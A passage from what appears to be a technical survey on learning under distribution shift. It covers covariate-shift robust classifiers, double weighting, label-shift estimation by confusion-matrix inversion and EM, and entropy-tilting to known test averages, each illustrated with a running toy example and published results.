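| Segment | 2.81 | 2.53 | 83.75 | 71% | 37% | 70% |
| Abalone | 1.58 | 1.58 | 6.91 | 46% | 42% | 43% |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 88% | 86% | 86% |

On the first three datasets, the robust classifier's log loss is close to that of a uniform guess, while the weighted classifier's is many times higher, so the robust classifier is much better than the weighted one when the probabilities matter. When the user needs only a single label, it is slightly better than a kernel classifier that ignores the shift, with accuracy one to three points higher.

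In *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, Liu and Ziebart (2017) acknowledge that the original method can be too conservative, especially with many features, and extend it to other losses. With 0-1 loss, training solves a small zero-sum game at each input. In 30 trials per dataset, each with 100 training examples, this version was 1 to 8 percentage points more accurate than an SVM on four datasets. Adding importance weights to the SVM left its accuracy unchanged to three digits.

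They also let the user specify how far the training averages generalise. The user chooses a distribution between the training and test inputs. The averages are reweighted to that distribution and constrain the adversary there. Choosing the training distribution gives the robust classifier, and choosing the test distribution gives importance weighting. In a simulated example with 5% label noise, the test loss fell as they widened the chosen distribution beyond the training inputs, then rose when it reached the test distribution.

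The choice can also differ between groups of features, called views. In one experiment, the training documents had English and French versions and the test documents had German and French ones. Both sets had French features, so the new method scaled the influence of those features by the ratio for French features alone. Its log loss was 1.88, compared with 2.44 for the original robust method, 10.39 for importance weighting and about 2.58 for a uniform guess among the six categories.

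The guarantee assumes that the learner knows the ratio. On two-class spam data, the original robust method had a log loss of 1.80, worse than always answering 50-50, which could not happen with a correct ratio and exact moments.

### The repaired guarantee

The guaranteed error of 0.30 does not hold on the toy problem's main test mix, but the test inputs and the reweighted moment give a new guarantee. The ambiguity set now contains every distribution with E[yx] = 0.12 and inputs in proportions 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

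Because the inputs are fixed, the dual from the section on cross-moments averages over them. With one multiplier μ, an input at x = 0 contributes 1/2 and an input at −1 or +1 contributes the larger of 1/2 and |μ|, so the learner minimises

0.8 · 1/2 + 0.2 · max(1/2, |μ|) − 0.12μ.

The minimum is 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.06 = 0.44, at μ = 1/2. This gives the same rule as before, and its true error on this mix equals the bound. With 1,000 training examples, a margin of two standard errors on the moment raises the bound to about 0.447.

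Adding the reweighted average label lowers the bound to 0.16, but only because the training data include examples at x = 0. Without those examples, the bound of 0.44 would still hold, since the rule already treats the labels at x = 0 as unknown.

*Optimal Binary Classifier Aggregation for General Losses* (Balsubramani and Freund, 2015) uses the same game to combine existing classifiers. The learner sees the unlabelled test inputs, and the adversary chooses their labels, which must agree with each classifier at least as often as its known accuracy requires. Adding constraints never raises the guaranteed loss, and the learner can compute the best guarantee by convex optimisation. But the accuracies usually come from training data, so under distribution shift they need the same correction as the toy moment.

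### Weighting both samples

Importance weighting has trouble where p_test(x)/p_train(x) is large, and the robust classifier where p_train(x)/p_test(x) is large, because it then makes confident predictions at only a few test inputs. Segovia-Martín and colleagues use two weight functions to avoid both problems:

β(x) = min( p_test(x)/p_train(x), C ) for training inputs,

α(x) = min( C · p_train(x)/p_test(x), 1 ) for test inputs.

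The constant C caps the training weights. At every x, α(x)p_test(x) equals β(x)p_train(x), so under covariate shift

E_test[α(x) f(x, y)] = E_train[β(x) f(x, y)]

for any function f. This holds even if neither support contains the other. The weighted training average is therefore an unbiased estimate of a moment on the test distribution, one that gives less weight to test inputs with little training data.

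The ambiguity set fixes the test inputs and requires the moments of α(x)Φ(x, y) to lie within margins λ of their estimates. The solution is a minimax risk classifier whose scores are multiplied by α(x). As α(x) approaches zero, the probabilities that the classifier gives the labels become equal.

The table shows the weights in the toy problem. The guarantees assume exact moments for y and yx. The effective size uses training weights rescaled to average 1.

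| Cap C | Training weights β at x = −1, 0, +1 | Test weights α at x = −1, 0, +1 | Effective size of 1,000 examples | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.3, 2.4, 0.3 | 1, 1, 1 | 505 | 0.16 |
| 1.2 | 0.3, 1.2, 0.3 | 1, 0.5, 1 | 667 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 1, 0.125, 1 | 1,000 | 0.44 |

A cap of 2.4 or more gives ordinary importance weighting. A cap of 0.3 makes the training weights all equal and the test weights proportional to p_train(x)/p_test(x), which gives the constraints of the robust classifier. Caps between 0.3 and 2.4 give intermediate weightings.

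Segovia-Martín and colleagues measure the gain with an error bound that grows with the largest training weight. If the largest uncapped weight is B, setting the cap C to B/√D tightens the bound on the moments as much as having D times as many examples would. In the toy problem, C = 1.2 corresponds to D = 4.

This overstates the benefit in the toy problem. The cap cuts the standard error of the average-label moment from 0.040 to 0.021, but it also halves the influence of x = 0 on that moment, so the multiplier doubles from 1/2 to 1. Sampling error in the moment therefore adds about as much to the guaranteed error as before, and the guarantee with exact moments is worse. Capping does not help here because the heavily weighted input makes up 80% of the test data.

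Giving up on inputs with large weights is worthwhile when they are rare. Suppose 1% of test inputs have a weight of 100 and the rest have weights near 1. These rare inputs double the second moment of the weights and so halve the effective sample size. Giving up on them raises the guaranteed error by at most half a percentage point in a two-class problem.

When the densities are unknown, the algorithm works as follows:

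1. Choose β for the training inputs and α for the test inputs so that the two weighted samples have nearly the same average kernel features. No β may exceed B/√D, every α must lie between 0 and 1, and a further limit keeps the α values close to 1 when D is small. At D = 1 every α equals 1, and this is ordinary kernel mean matching.
2. Compute the β-weighted averages of the features on the labelled training examples.
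3. Find the smallest margins λ that at least one labelling of the test inputs can satisfy.
4. Solve the dual problem, which gives the classifier and its minimax risk.
5. Repeat for several values of D and keep the one with the lowest minimax risk.

This avoids ordinary cross-validation, which is invalid under covariate shift because the held-out examples come from the training distribution. But the margins in step 3 only ensure that the ambiguity set is not empty. The set may not contain the true distribution, so the minimax risk is an estimate of the error, not a guaranteed upper bound. Finding the most probable label at prediction time does not require α, because multiplying every score at an input by the same positive number does not change which is largest.

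### Double weighting in tests

In simulations, Segovia-Martín and colleagues drew inputs from two bell curves on a plane. The label depended on the sign of the product of the two coordinates, so the rule that worked around one centre was reversed around the other. They varied how often each curve occurred in the training and test data, ran 1,000 repetitions with 100 training and 100 test examples each, and gave every method the true densities. Importance weighting did badly at one extreme, where one curve supplied 5% of the training inputs and 55% of the test inputs. The robust method did badly at the other, where training covered both curves and 95% of the test inputs came from one of them. Double weighting did well across the range.

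They built 21 scenarios from real data. For each of four UCI datasets, they created four shifts by sampling training and test examples with different probabilities on either side of a median. The other five scenarios are pairs of topics from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts whose training and test parts come from different periods. The table gives the average error rate, in percent, over each dataset's scenarios. The record compares the better of the two double-weighting versions (0-1 and log loss) with the best of five earlier methods, using errors rounded to two decimals.

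| Dataset | Wins, ties, losses | Relative weights | Kernel mean matching | Double weighting, D fixed at 1 | Double weighting, D chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 2, 1, 1 | 33.3 | 34.3 | 35.8 | 32.5 |
| Breast cancer | 4, 0, 0 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Haberman | 2, 0, 2 | 31.0 | 36.8 | 41.0 | 30.5 |
| Ringnorm | 0, 3, 1 | 25.0 | 26.3 | 26.5 | 25.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 5, 0, 0 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 20.2 | 17.0 |

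The double-weighting columns show the 0-1 version, which has 13 wins, 4 ties and 4 losses. Its average error on the 16 UCI scenarios is 23.0%, against 23.5% for relative weights, the simpler remedy that also caps the weights. Double weighting helps on Haberman, a small set of records on breast cancer surgery, where choosing D cuts the error by about ten points compared with D = 1. The error there hardly changes for any D between 4 and 100. About 76% of the examples in the full Blood and Haberman datasets belong to one class, so always predicting that class would give an error of about 24% on the unshifted data. The biased sampling may have changed these proportions, but none of the methods looks strong on these two datasets. The table of real-data results also has no unweighted classifier, so we can't tell from it whether adapting to the shift helped at all.

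### Why the gap on 20 Newsgroups is so large

Weighting the test inputs contributes little to the five largest wins. At D = 1, every test weight is 1 and the training weights are those of kernel mean matching, yet the error is already 20.2% instead of 38.4%. That drop is about 85% of the improvement, and the remaining three percentage points come from double weighting.

The explanation must therefore lie in how the methods train their classifiers once they have the weights. The minimax method averages its objective over the test inputs and sets a separate margin for each feature, which gives each feature its own penalty. Each earlier method uses a single tuned penalty strength for all features. With 1,000 features and only 1,000 training examples, the penalty can matter a lot. The experiments do not separate its effect from the effect of averaging over the test inputs.

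The baselines also look weak. Their errors are about 40%, while always predicting the larger class would give an average error of 45%. Hu and colleagues got an error of 19% with a plain linear model on a different task built from the same posts, using a random split instead of a split by date. The most useful missing comparison would be a well-tuned, unweighted linear classifier.

No independent group appears to have reproduced the 20 Newsgroups result, although the code is public. Jiao and colleagues reuse the Blood, Haberman and breast cancer data with the same kind of biased sampling, but they compare variants of their own method. *A Unified View of Double-Weighting for Marginal Distribution Shift* (Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu, 2025) reports further gains and extends the approach to label shift and to training data from several sources. It is a follow-up by the same three researchers,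 and it remains unclear whether the gap would persist against stronger baselines.

### Declining to predict

A classifier that gives every label the same probability is safe under log loss, but its answer may be useless to a doctor or chemist. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) drops test inputs that barely overlap with the training data. It uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels meant to contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Conformal prediction chooses the size of these sets using labelled examples held out from training, which need importance weights under covariate shift.

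Their method chooses weights for the held-out examples and the test inputs together, much as double weighting does. The user sets the minimum share of test inputs to keep. Most of the test weights end up near 0 or 1, so the method discards the test inputs with low weights and runs ordinary kernel mean matching again on the rest.

Their bound on the gap between promised and actual coverage has one term for the remaining mismatch between the two samples and another that shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size. Discarding test inputs with little training support reduces both. On benchmarks for predicting the properties of molecules, their approach cut the coverage gap by more than half compared with existing methods. The coverage guarantee then applies only to the inputs the method keeps, and the discarded inputs have to be handled some other way.

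## When class proportions change

Class proportions can change even when the training and test inputs overlap completely. Under label shift, the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so only the new proportions are unknown. A learner can estimate these proportions from unlabelled test inputs and correct its predictions, or prepare for all plausible proportions if it has no such inputs.

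### Correcting the predicted probabilities

Write p for the training distribution and q for the test distribution. Label shift means that q(x|y) = p(x|y), and Bayes' rule gives p(x|y) = p(y|x)p(x)/p(y). Therefore

q(y|x) ∝ q(y) · p(x|y) ∝ (q(y)/p(y)) · p(y|x).

The factor p(x) is the same for every label, so it cancels. To correct a prediction without retraining the classifier, the learner multiplies each label's probability by its class weight w(y) = q(y)/p(y) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

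In the toy problem, suppose the share of +1 labels falls from 0.633 in training to 0.2 in testing. The class weights are then 0.316 for +1 and 2.18 for −1. At x = +1, multiplying the training probabilities by these weights gives 0.8 × 0.316 = 0.253 for +1 and 0.2 × 2.18 = 0.436 for −1, so the probability of a +1 label falls from 0.8 to 0.37 and the best prediction becomes −1. At x = 0, the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.57, and the best prediction stays +1. The corrected rule has a test error of 0.178, compared with 0.239 for the rule that was best in training.

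The learner could instead retrain with the class weights as importance weights. But such weights lose their effect in networks that fit every training label, and correcting the outputs avoids that problem.

### Estimating the proportions from the classifier's answers

The simplest estimator needs only the classifier's answers. Lipton and colleagues, who analysed it for modern classifiers, found a forerunner in epidemiology from 1966.

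The best training rule answers +1 at x = 0 and x = +1. Labelled training data show that it does so for 89.5% of class +1 and 27.3% of class −1. These rates depend only on the inputs within each class, so label shift leaves them alone. In use, the rule answers +1 for 39.7% of inputs. If π is the share of +1 labels, then

0.895π + 0.273(1 − π) = 0.397,

which gives π = 0.124/0.622 = 0.2.

With k classes there are k such equations, μ = Cw, where μ_i is the share of test inputs that the classifier assigns to class i, and C_ij is the share of training examples that it assigns to class i and whose true label is j. Inverting the confusion matrix C gives the class weights, w = C⁻¹μ. The k equations are moment equations because each one requires the reweighted training data to reproduce the test frequency of one predicted class.

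The classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, but every class in the test data must occur in training, and C must be invertible. C is not invertible if the classifier cannot tell two classes apart. If the inputs of one class are distributed like an even mixture of two others, no estimator can separate that class from the mixture, however much unlabelled data it has. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2025) rules out such cases by requiring the class distributions to be linearly independent.

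A weak classifier also makes the estimate noisy. With 1,000 test inputs and known rates, the standard error of the 0.397 is 0.015. Dividing by 0.622 raises it to 0.025 for π, and dividing by 0.1 would raise it to 0.15. For n training examples and m test inputs, Lipton and colleagues bound the squared error of the weights by a constant times

(1/σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m),

where σ is the smallest singular value of C, a measure of how close C is to being non-invertible. The bound grows with the size of the true weights, so they recommend training on equally many examples of each class when nobody knows what proportions to expect.

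The bound holds only if n is large compared with 1/σ². With less data, the estimated matrix may be nearly singular and its inverse wildly wrong. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, therefore estimate the change θ = w − 1 by minimising

‖Cθ − b‖ + Δ‖θ‖,

where b is the difference between the test and training frequencies of each answer, and Δ reflects the uncertainty in C. The penalty pulls the estimate towards no shift. Their error bound needs no minimum sample size and shrinks like 1/√n and 1/√m.

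They also give a rule for ignoring the estimate. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the learner should use the weights only if

m ≥ 1 / ( θ_max² (σ − 1/√n)² ),

where θ_max is the largest shift it wants to guard against. For the toy rule and 1,000 training examples, about 12 test inputs are enough if the share may fall to 0.2. If it may fall only to 0.6, the learner needs about 2,000, because a small correction is easily lost in the noise.

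### Expectation maximisation

In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed a method that uses the classifier's predicted probabilities instead of its predicted classes. The method is a case of expectation maximisation (EM), a general procedure for estimation with missing data. Here the missing data are the test labels.

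1. Start with the training proportions.
2. Correct the probabilities for every test input, using the current proportions.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over the test inputs to get new proportions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the proportions stop changing.

In the toy problem, the estimated share of +1 labels starts at 0.633, falls to 0.455, 0.353 and 0.296, and eventually settles at 0.2. Averaging the uncorrected predictions, a common shortcut, amounts to stopping at 0.455.

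Each round raises the likelihood, the probability that the current proportions give to the test inputs. Saerens and colleagues warned that the procedure might stop at a local maximum. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) later ruled this out. The log-likelihood is concave because it is a sum of logarithms of linear functions of the proportions.

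Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial data with two equally common classes. When one class made up only 10% of the test data, EM estimated its share at 14.7% and matrix inversion at 18.1%. Correcting the outputs with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true proportions gave. On a diabetes dataset, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.3%.

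When the class proportions had not changed, the correction reduced accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%. They therefore suggest testing for a change before applying the correction. If the proportions are unchanged, twice the gain in log-likelihood approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of classes minus one. In their simulations, the test detected every real change and raised no false alarms.

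### Why calibration matters

EM assumes that the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that among the inputs to which it gives a label a probability of 0.8, 80% have that label. But modern neural networks tend to be overconfident.

Suppose the toy classifier gave +1 probabilities of 0.05, 0.98 and 0.95 at the three inputs, instead of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. EM would then converge to a share of 0.36 instead of 0.2, however much test data it had. Matrix inversion would still give 0.2, because the classifier's predicted labels would be the same.

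Alexandari and colleagues recalibrate the classifier on held-out training data before running EM. Temperature scaling, the usual method, divides all the network's scores by one fitted number. Their preferred version also adds a fitted constant for each class. The table shows median squared errors of the estimated class weights. The regularised column gives results for the method of Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, applied to probabilities with the same class constants.

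| Test data | EM, uncalibrated | EM, temperature scaling | EM, with class constants | Regularised inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, severe shift | 0.0080 | 0.0069 | 0.0002 | 0.0009 |
| CIFAR-100, severe shift | 1.72 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-100, mild shift | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Eye scans, healthy share from 73% to 50% | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.42 |

Without calibration, EM is far worse than regularised inversion on the CIFAR data. With the class constants, it is usually the best method, except under mild shift with 100 classes.

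Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* why EM can be more accurate than matrix inversion. Inversion treats x = 0 and x = +1 alike because the classifier predicts +1 at both, while EM also uses the difference between the probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. In the toy problem the two methods have nearly equal standard errors, 0.025 for inversion and 0.024 for EM with 1,000 test inputs. On larger problems, they found that calibrated EM had a squared error 2 to 10 times lower. EM did no better than inversion when they ran it on probabilities computed from the confusion matrix alone, so the gain comes from the finer probabilities, not the likelihood. Their error bound has one term that shrinks like 1/√m and another proportional to the calibration error, which more test data cannot remove.

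Calibrated EM remains the standard baseline. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026) reports that its method consistently outperformed calibrated EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under several kinds of calibration, though both are small image benchmarks and the shifts were simulated. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) addresses class proportions that keep changing while the classifier is in use.

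### Guarding against every proportion

A carmaker may not be able to collect images from every city before its cars drive there. Without these unlabelled test inputs, it cannot estimate the new class proportions. Under label shift, however, a rule's error within each class stays fixed, so its worst-case error over all proportions is the larger of its two class errors. In the toy problem, the minimax rule is the one from the discussion of groups that sometimes answers −1 at x = +1. Its error is 0.222 in both classes.

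No rule can guarantee a lower error, because the best achievable error, as a function of π, is concave and peaks at π = 0.30 with the same value, 0.222. At that share the corrected chance at x = +1 is one half, so both answers are equally good there. Minimizing the worst-case error has long been known as the min-max criterion, and Saerens and colleagues mention it as the alternative to estimating the proportions.

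In *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020) consider it too pessimistic to let an adversary choose any class proportions, so they limit the choice to a KL ball around the training proportions. In the toy problem, a radius of 0.1 allows shares from 0.41 to 0.84. The ordinary rule is best over that range, so the robust learner keeps it. Once the radius exceeds about 0.23, the ball includes the share of 0.30, and the solution is the minimax rule for all proportions, which stays the same at any larger radius.

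For neural networks, Zhang and colleagues train the classifier and the adversary together:

1. Start with the same adversarial probability π(y) for every class.
2. Draw a small batch of training examples, weight each by π(y)/p(y), and update the network as usual.
3. Multiply each π(y) by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss of that class in the batch.
4. If π lies outside the ball, pull it towards the training proportions by taking a weighted geometric mean of the two. Rescale π to sum to 1.

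The last step replaces an exact projection onto the ball, which would require solving a separate optimisation problem at every update. The method also caps the loss passed to the adversary, because one noisy batch could otherwise change π drastically.

The experiments used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A standard network has an error of about 24% overall but about 80% on its hardest classes. Each trained network's worst-case error was found by searching for the class proportions within a given distance that raised its error most. The method lowered this error by about 8 percentage points on the training images, but only by about 2.5 on validation images. A training radius of 0.1 worked best, and larger radii made training unstable. The radius did not predict how large a shift the network could withstand.

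Training from the start with the worst class proportions found did not help on the hard classes and did worse on the easy ones. That experiment was meant to represent a learner with a perfect estimate of the test proportions. But such a learner could instead train normally and then correct its outputs for those proportions. The comparison leaves out this option, so it does not show that guarding against the worst proportions beats estimating the actual ones.

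The two approaches can also be combined. *From matrix inversion to constraints*, a 2026 paper, replaces the single estimate with a confidence region for the class weights that is valid for finite samples. A learner can guard against every proportion in such a region. In the toy example with 1,000 test inputs, shares within two standard errors of the estimate range from 0.15 to 0.25. The corrected rule has an error of at most 0.20 over that range, compared with 0.222 for the minimax rule that ignores the test inputs.

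### Label shift as a set of moment constraints

Label shift can change the moments, so fixing them at their training values does not describe it. When the share of +1 labels falls to 0.2, E[y] moves from 0.27 to −0.6 and E[yx] from 0.4 to 0.5. An ambiguity set that fixes either moment at its training value therefore excludes the test distribution.

A different choice of features solves this. The mean of x within class +1 is 0.316 whatever the class proportions, so

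E[(x − 0.316) · 1{y = +1}] = 0

for every π, where 1{·} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Class −1 has a similar constraint with mean −0.545. Both are ordinary expectation constraints, so the set is convex and the minimax theorem applies. The resulting rule answers +1 with probabilities 0.10, 0.55 and 1 at the three inputs, and its error is at most 0.307 for any class proportions. Adding the mean of x² within each class fixes the class distributions, as it did for the minimax probability machine, and lowers the bound to 0.222.

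Other guarantees also hold under label shift if the learner establishes them separately for each class. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows this for the label sets of conformal prediction. If the learner uses training data to set a separate threshold for each class, the promised coverage holds within every class under any label shift, and no test labels are needed. The guarantee no longer applies if the distribution of inputs within a class changes.

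### When the classes themselves change

The label shift assumption seldom holds exactly. Garg, Erickson and colleagues point out in *RLSbench* (2023) that during the COVID-19 epidemic, the share of positive cases changed along with treatments, the age of the infected and the virus itself.

The main test mix of the toy problem, with 80% of inputs at x = 0, is covariate shift, which makes the estimates of class proportions wrong. The ordinary rule predicts +1 for 90% of these inputs, slightly more than it would if every label were +1. Inverting the confusion matrix therefore gives class +1 a share of 1.008 and class −1 a negative weight. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero, after which the learner always predicts +1. EM also ends at a share of 1 for class +1. The table shows error rates with unlimited data.

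| Test data | Ordinary rule | Estimated proportions, corrected outputs | Minimax over all proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.222 |
| Label shift, share of +1 falls to 0.2 | 0.239 | 0.178 | 0.222 |
| Label shift, share of +1 rises to 0.95 | 0.114 | 0.050 | 0.222 |
| Covariate shift, main test mix | 0.120 | 0.180 | 0.137 |

Under label shift, estimating the class proportions from the test inputs is never worse than using the ordinary rule or the minimax rule, but it does the most harm when the label shift assumption fails. The minimax rule is less vulnerable to that failure because it does not adjust to the test inputs, although its guarantee of 0.222 does not apply in that case. A learner without test inputs can choose only between the ordinary rule and the minimax rule, and the ordinary rule is better whenever the share of +1 labels is above 0.30.

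Lipton and colleagues describe a check that would reveal the mistake here. If label shift holds, the training inputs weighted by the estimated class weights should resemble the test inputs. Here they do not, because label shift cannot put 80% of the inputs at x = 0. The check cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift when both explain the inputs equally well, as in the earlier example with proportions 0.14, 0.45 and 0.41.

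RLSbench measures how much changes in class proportions matter on real data. It has 560 pairs of training and test sets from 14 image, text and tabular datasets, in which the classes change in natural ways and the researchers also vary the class proportions. Popular methods for adapting to new data often did worse than ordinary training when the proportions changed severely. Two corrections recovered most of the lost accuracy. The first balances the classes during training, using the classifier's own predictions for the test inputs, and the second adjusts the classifier's outputs using estimated class proportions. Together they often added 2 to 10 percentage points of accuracy under large shifts and changed it by less than half a point when the proportions stayed the same. Adjusting the outputs made some methods slightly worse when the shift was mild. On text, the best approach overall was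 ordinary training with adjusted outputs.

So the estimators can tolerate some change within the classes, but Garg and colleagues leave open the mathematical question of how much. Others weaken the assumption. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) lets the chance of a disease change differently at each age, while the symptoms of patients with the same age and diagnosis keep their distribution. In *Entropic Projection Alignment*, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) work with sparse joint shift, in which the label and a few features may change together. Label shift is the case with no such features. They warn that if no single model does well on both the training and the test data, no reweighting method can be expected to work.

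## When only some averages of the test data are known

Importance weights and estimates of class proportions both need a sample of test inputs, but often a learner has only a few summary figures. For example, privacy rules may stop a hospital from sharing patient records but let it publish its patients' average age and the share who are women. The learner can then train for one distribution that matches the figures, or for all such distributions.

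### The nearest distribution with the right averages

Solomon Kullback's 1959 principle of minimum discriminating information selects, from all distributions with the known averages, the distribution Q closest to a reference distribution, here the training distribution P. Closeness is measured by relative entropy, also called the KL divergence, KL(Q, P). *Maximum Entropy Model Correction in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the principle as correcting the reference as little as the averages allow. If the reference is uniform over n outcomes, KL(Q, P) equals log n minus the entropy of Q, so the principle becomes the maximum entropy principle.

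Suppose the learner knows that E[ψ_j(z)] = c_j for several functions ψ_j. With a multiplier λ_j for each average, the Lagrange argument for maximum entropy carries over, and the training probability p(z) appears as an extra factor in the solution:

q(z) = p(z) · exp( Σ_j λ_j ψ_j(z) ) / K(λ),

where K(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is an exponential tilt of the training distribution. Call it P_λ. Any other distribution Q with the same averages satisfies

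KL(Q, P) = KL(Q, P_λ) + KL(P_λ, P),

because log(P_λ/P) is a constant plus a weighted sum of the ψ_j and so has the same expected value under Q as under P_λ. The first term on the right is positive unless Q is P_λ, so the tilt is the only minimum. To find the multipliers, the learner minimises log K(λ) − Σ λ_j c_j, a convex problem with one unknown per average.

In the toy problem, suppose the learner hears only that x is nonzero in 20% of test cases, which means E[x²] = 0.2. The training inputs are equally common, so the tilt gives x = −1 and x = +1 a weight of e^λ each and x = 0 a weight of 1. The condition

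2e^λ / (1 + 2e^λ) = 0.2

gives e^λ = 1/8, or λ = −ln 8. The tilted inputs have probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, which is exactly the main test mix. The tilt depends only on x, so the label probabilities at each input stay the same, and the estimated error of the best rule is 0.12, its true value.

A reweighted sample can't match every average. If all the training patients are men, no weights will bring the share of women above zero. Matching gets harder as the number of averages grows. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, use the same tilt to correct generative models, for example when a protein model produces some structures too often. In one of their simulations, they could not compute the multipliers from samples with more than 30 constraints. When they replaced the exact constraints with a penalty for missing them, they could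 handle up to 1,000.

### The same average from different inputs

The toy learner was lucky, because other input mixes also have 20% of inputs away from zero.

| Test inputs at x = −1, 0, +1 | KL divergence from training | Error of the best rule | Error of "always +1" | Error of "+1 only at x = 0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 (the tilt) | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
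| 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A learner using the tilt would rate the last two rules as equally good. But if all the nonzero inputs are at x = −1, "always +1" makes twice as many mistakes as the other rule. Knowing E[x] as well would reveal this, since E[x] is −0.2 in that case and 0 under the tilt.

The estimated error of the best rule is correct in every row because the rule's error at the three inputs is 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, which equals 0.1 + 0.1x². Its expected value therefore depends only on E[x²], which the learner knows. The error of "always +1" at the same inputs is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2, which is not a function of x².

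Sheng, Sun and Huang (2026) state the general condition in *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift*. Under covariate shift, the tilted estimate converges to the right value if either the logarithm of the density ratio or the expected outcome is a constant plus a weighted sum of the matched functions. Statisticians call the method entropy balancing and have long used it to make a control group resemble a treated group. *Entropy Balancing for Causal Generalization with Target Sample Summary Information* (2022) uses it to generalize a treatment effect to a new population.

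In their simulations, Sheng and colleagues gave the learner the test means of three covariates and of the square of one of them. When the shift also depended on the product of two covariates, the estimate stayed biased however large the samples were, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value too rarely. Their method lets the analyst specify a different form for the density ratio, and with the correct form it removed most of the bias. They also give a test of the chosen form, but it requires more known averages than the form has free parameters, so it can't be used on the toy learner, which has one average and one multiplier.

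### Correcting for where the collectors went

The reference distribution need not be the training distribution. In *Correcting sample selection bias in maximum entropy density estimation*, Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2005) aim to map where a species lives from museum and herbarium records. Collectors mostly visit places near roads, towns and rivers, so a map fitted to the raw records partly shows where they went.

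If the species occurs at site x with probability π(x) and collectors visit it with probability s(x), the records follow a distribution proportional to π(x)s(x). One correction weights each record by 1/s(x) to estimate the averages of features f, such as altitude and rainfall, and then applies maximum entropy. Another takes s as the reference distribution, finds the distribution proportional to s(x)·exp(λ·f(x)) that matches the feature averages of the biased records, and then drops s, leaving exp(λ·f(x)) as the estimate for the whole map. When s is unknown, a third version replaces it with a list of sites where anyone has recorded any species.

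They tested the corrections on 226 species in six regions, using separately planned surveys as test data. The table shows the plain average of the six regional results. AUC is the probability that the map ranks a site where the species was found above one where it was not. A uniform map has a log loss of 14.2 and an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | Log loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 13.30 | 0.72 |
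| Reweighted averages | 13.82 | 0.68 |
| Tilt of the estimated visits | 13.74 | 0.74 |
| Tilt of the listed sites | 13.76 | 0.75 |

Tilting the visits improved the ranking of sites, substantially in some regions, but all three corrections made the probabilities worse. Dudík and colleagues suggest that this was because their estimate of s was inaccurate, or because s was zero over large parts of the map. The ranking matters more than the probabilities to someone deciding where to look for a rare plant. Reweighting the averages, which has the strongest theoretical guarantee, did worst on both measures.

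### A robust layer for sampling error

A learner tilts a sample and not the true training distribution, so with little data the result can be far off. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, therefore add a worst-case step:

1. Collect in a set Π all distributions whose averages lie in the known ranges.
2. Tilt the training sample as little as possible so that it belongs to Π. Call the result P′.
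3. Choose the predictor with the lowest worst-case loss over all Q in Π with KL(P′, Q) ≤ r.

In the third step, every distribution the adversary may choose still has the known averages, which an ordinary KL ball would not ensure. The divergence is also reversed, as in the generative ambiguity sets of Wen and Yang, so the adversary can add outcomes but not remove any. If the averages are known exactly, the worst-case loss is the smallest value over α and ν of

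α + ν·c − e^(−r) · exp( E_P′[ log(α − ℓ + ν·ψ) ] ),

subject to α ≥ ℓ − ν·ψ at every possible outcome. This leaves one unknown per average plus one more, and the problem is convex if the loss is.

Their guarantee comes from large deviation theory, which studies how fast the probability of an unusual sample shrinks as the sample grows. If P^f is the tilt of the true training distribution, the chosen predictor's risk under P^f exceeds the computed worst case with probability at most about e^(−rN) for N examples. Sutter and colleagues also prove that no bound with the same guarantee computed from the tilted sample is lower in the limit of large N.

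With 1,000 toy examples and r = 0.003, e^(−rN) is 0.05, and the bound for the best rule is 0.146 if the tilted sample has the exact proportions. That guarantee is only approximate. When the number of outcomes is finite, an exact version multiplies the probability by (N + 1) raised to the number of outcomes. With six outcomes this factor is about 10¹⁸, so keeping the failure probability at 5% requires a radius of 0.044, which raises the bound to 0.24, twice the true error.

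The guarantee applies to P^f, not to the test distribution, and more data does not remove this difference. For the rule "always +1", the approximate bound is 0.21, but the error is 0.24 if the nonzero test inputs are all at x = −1.
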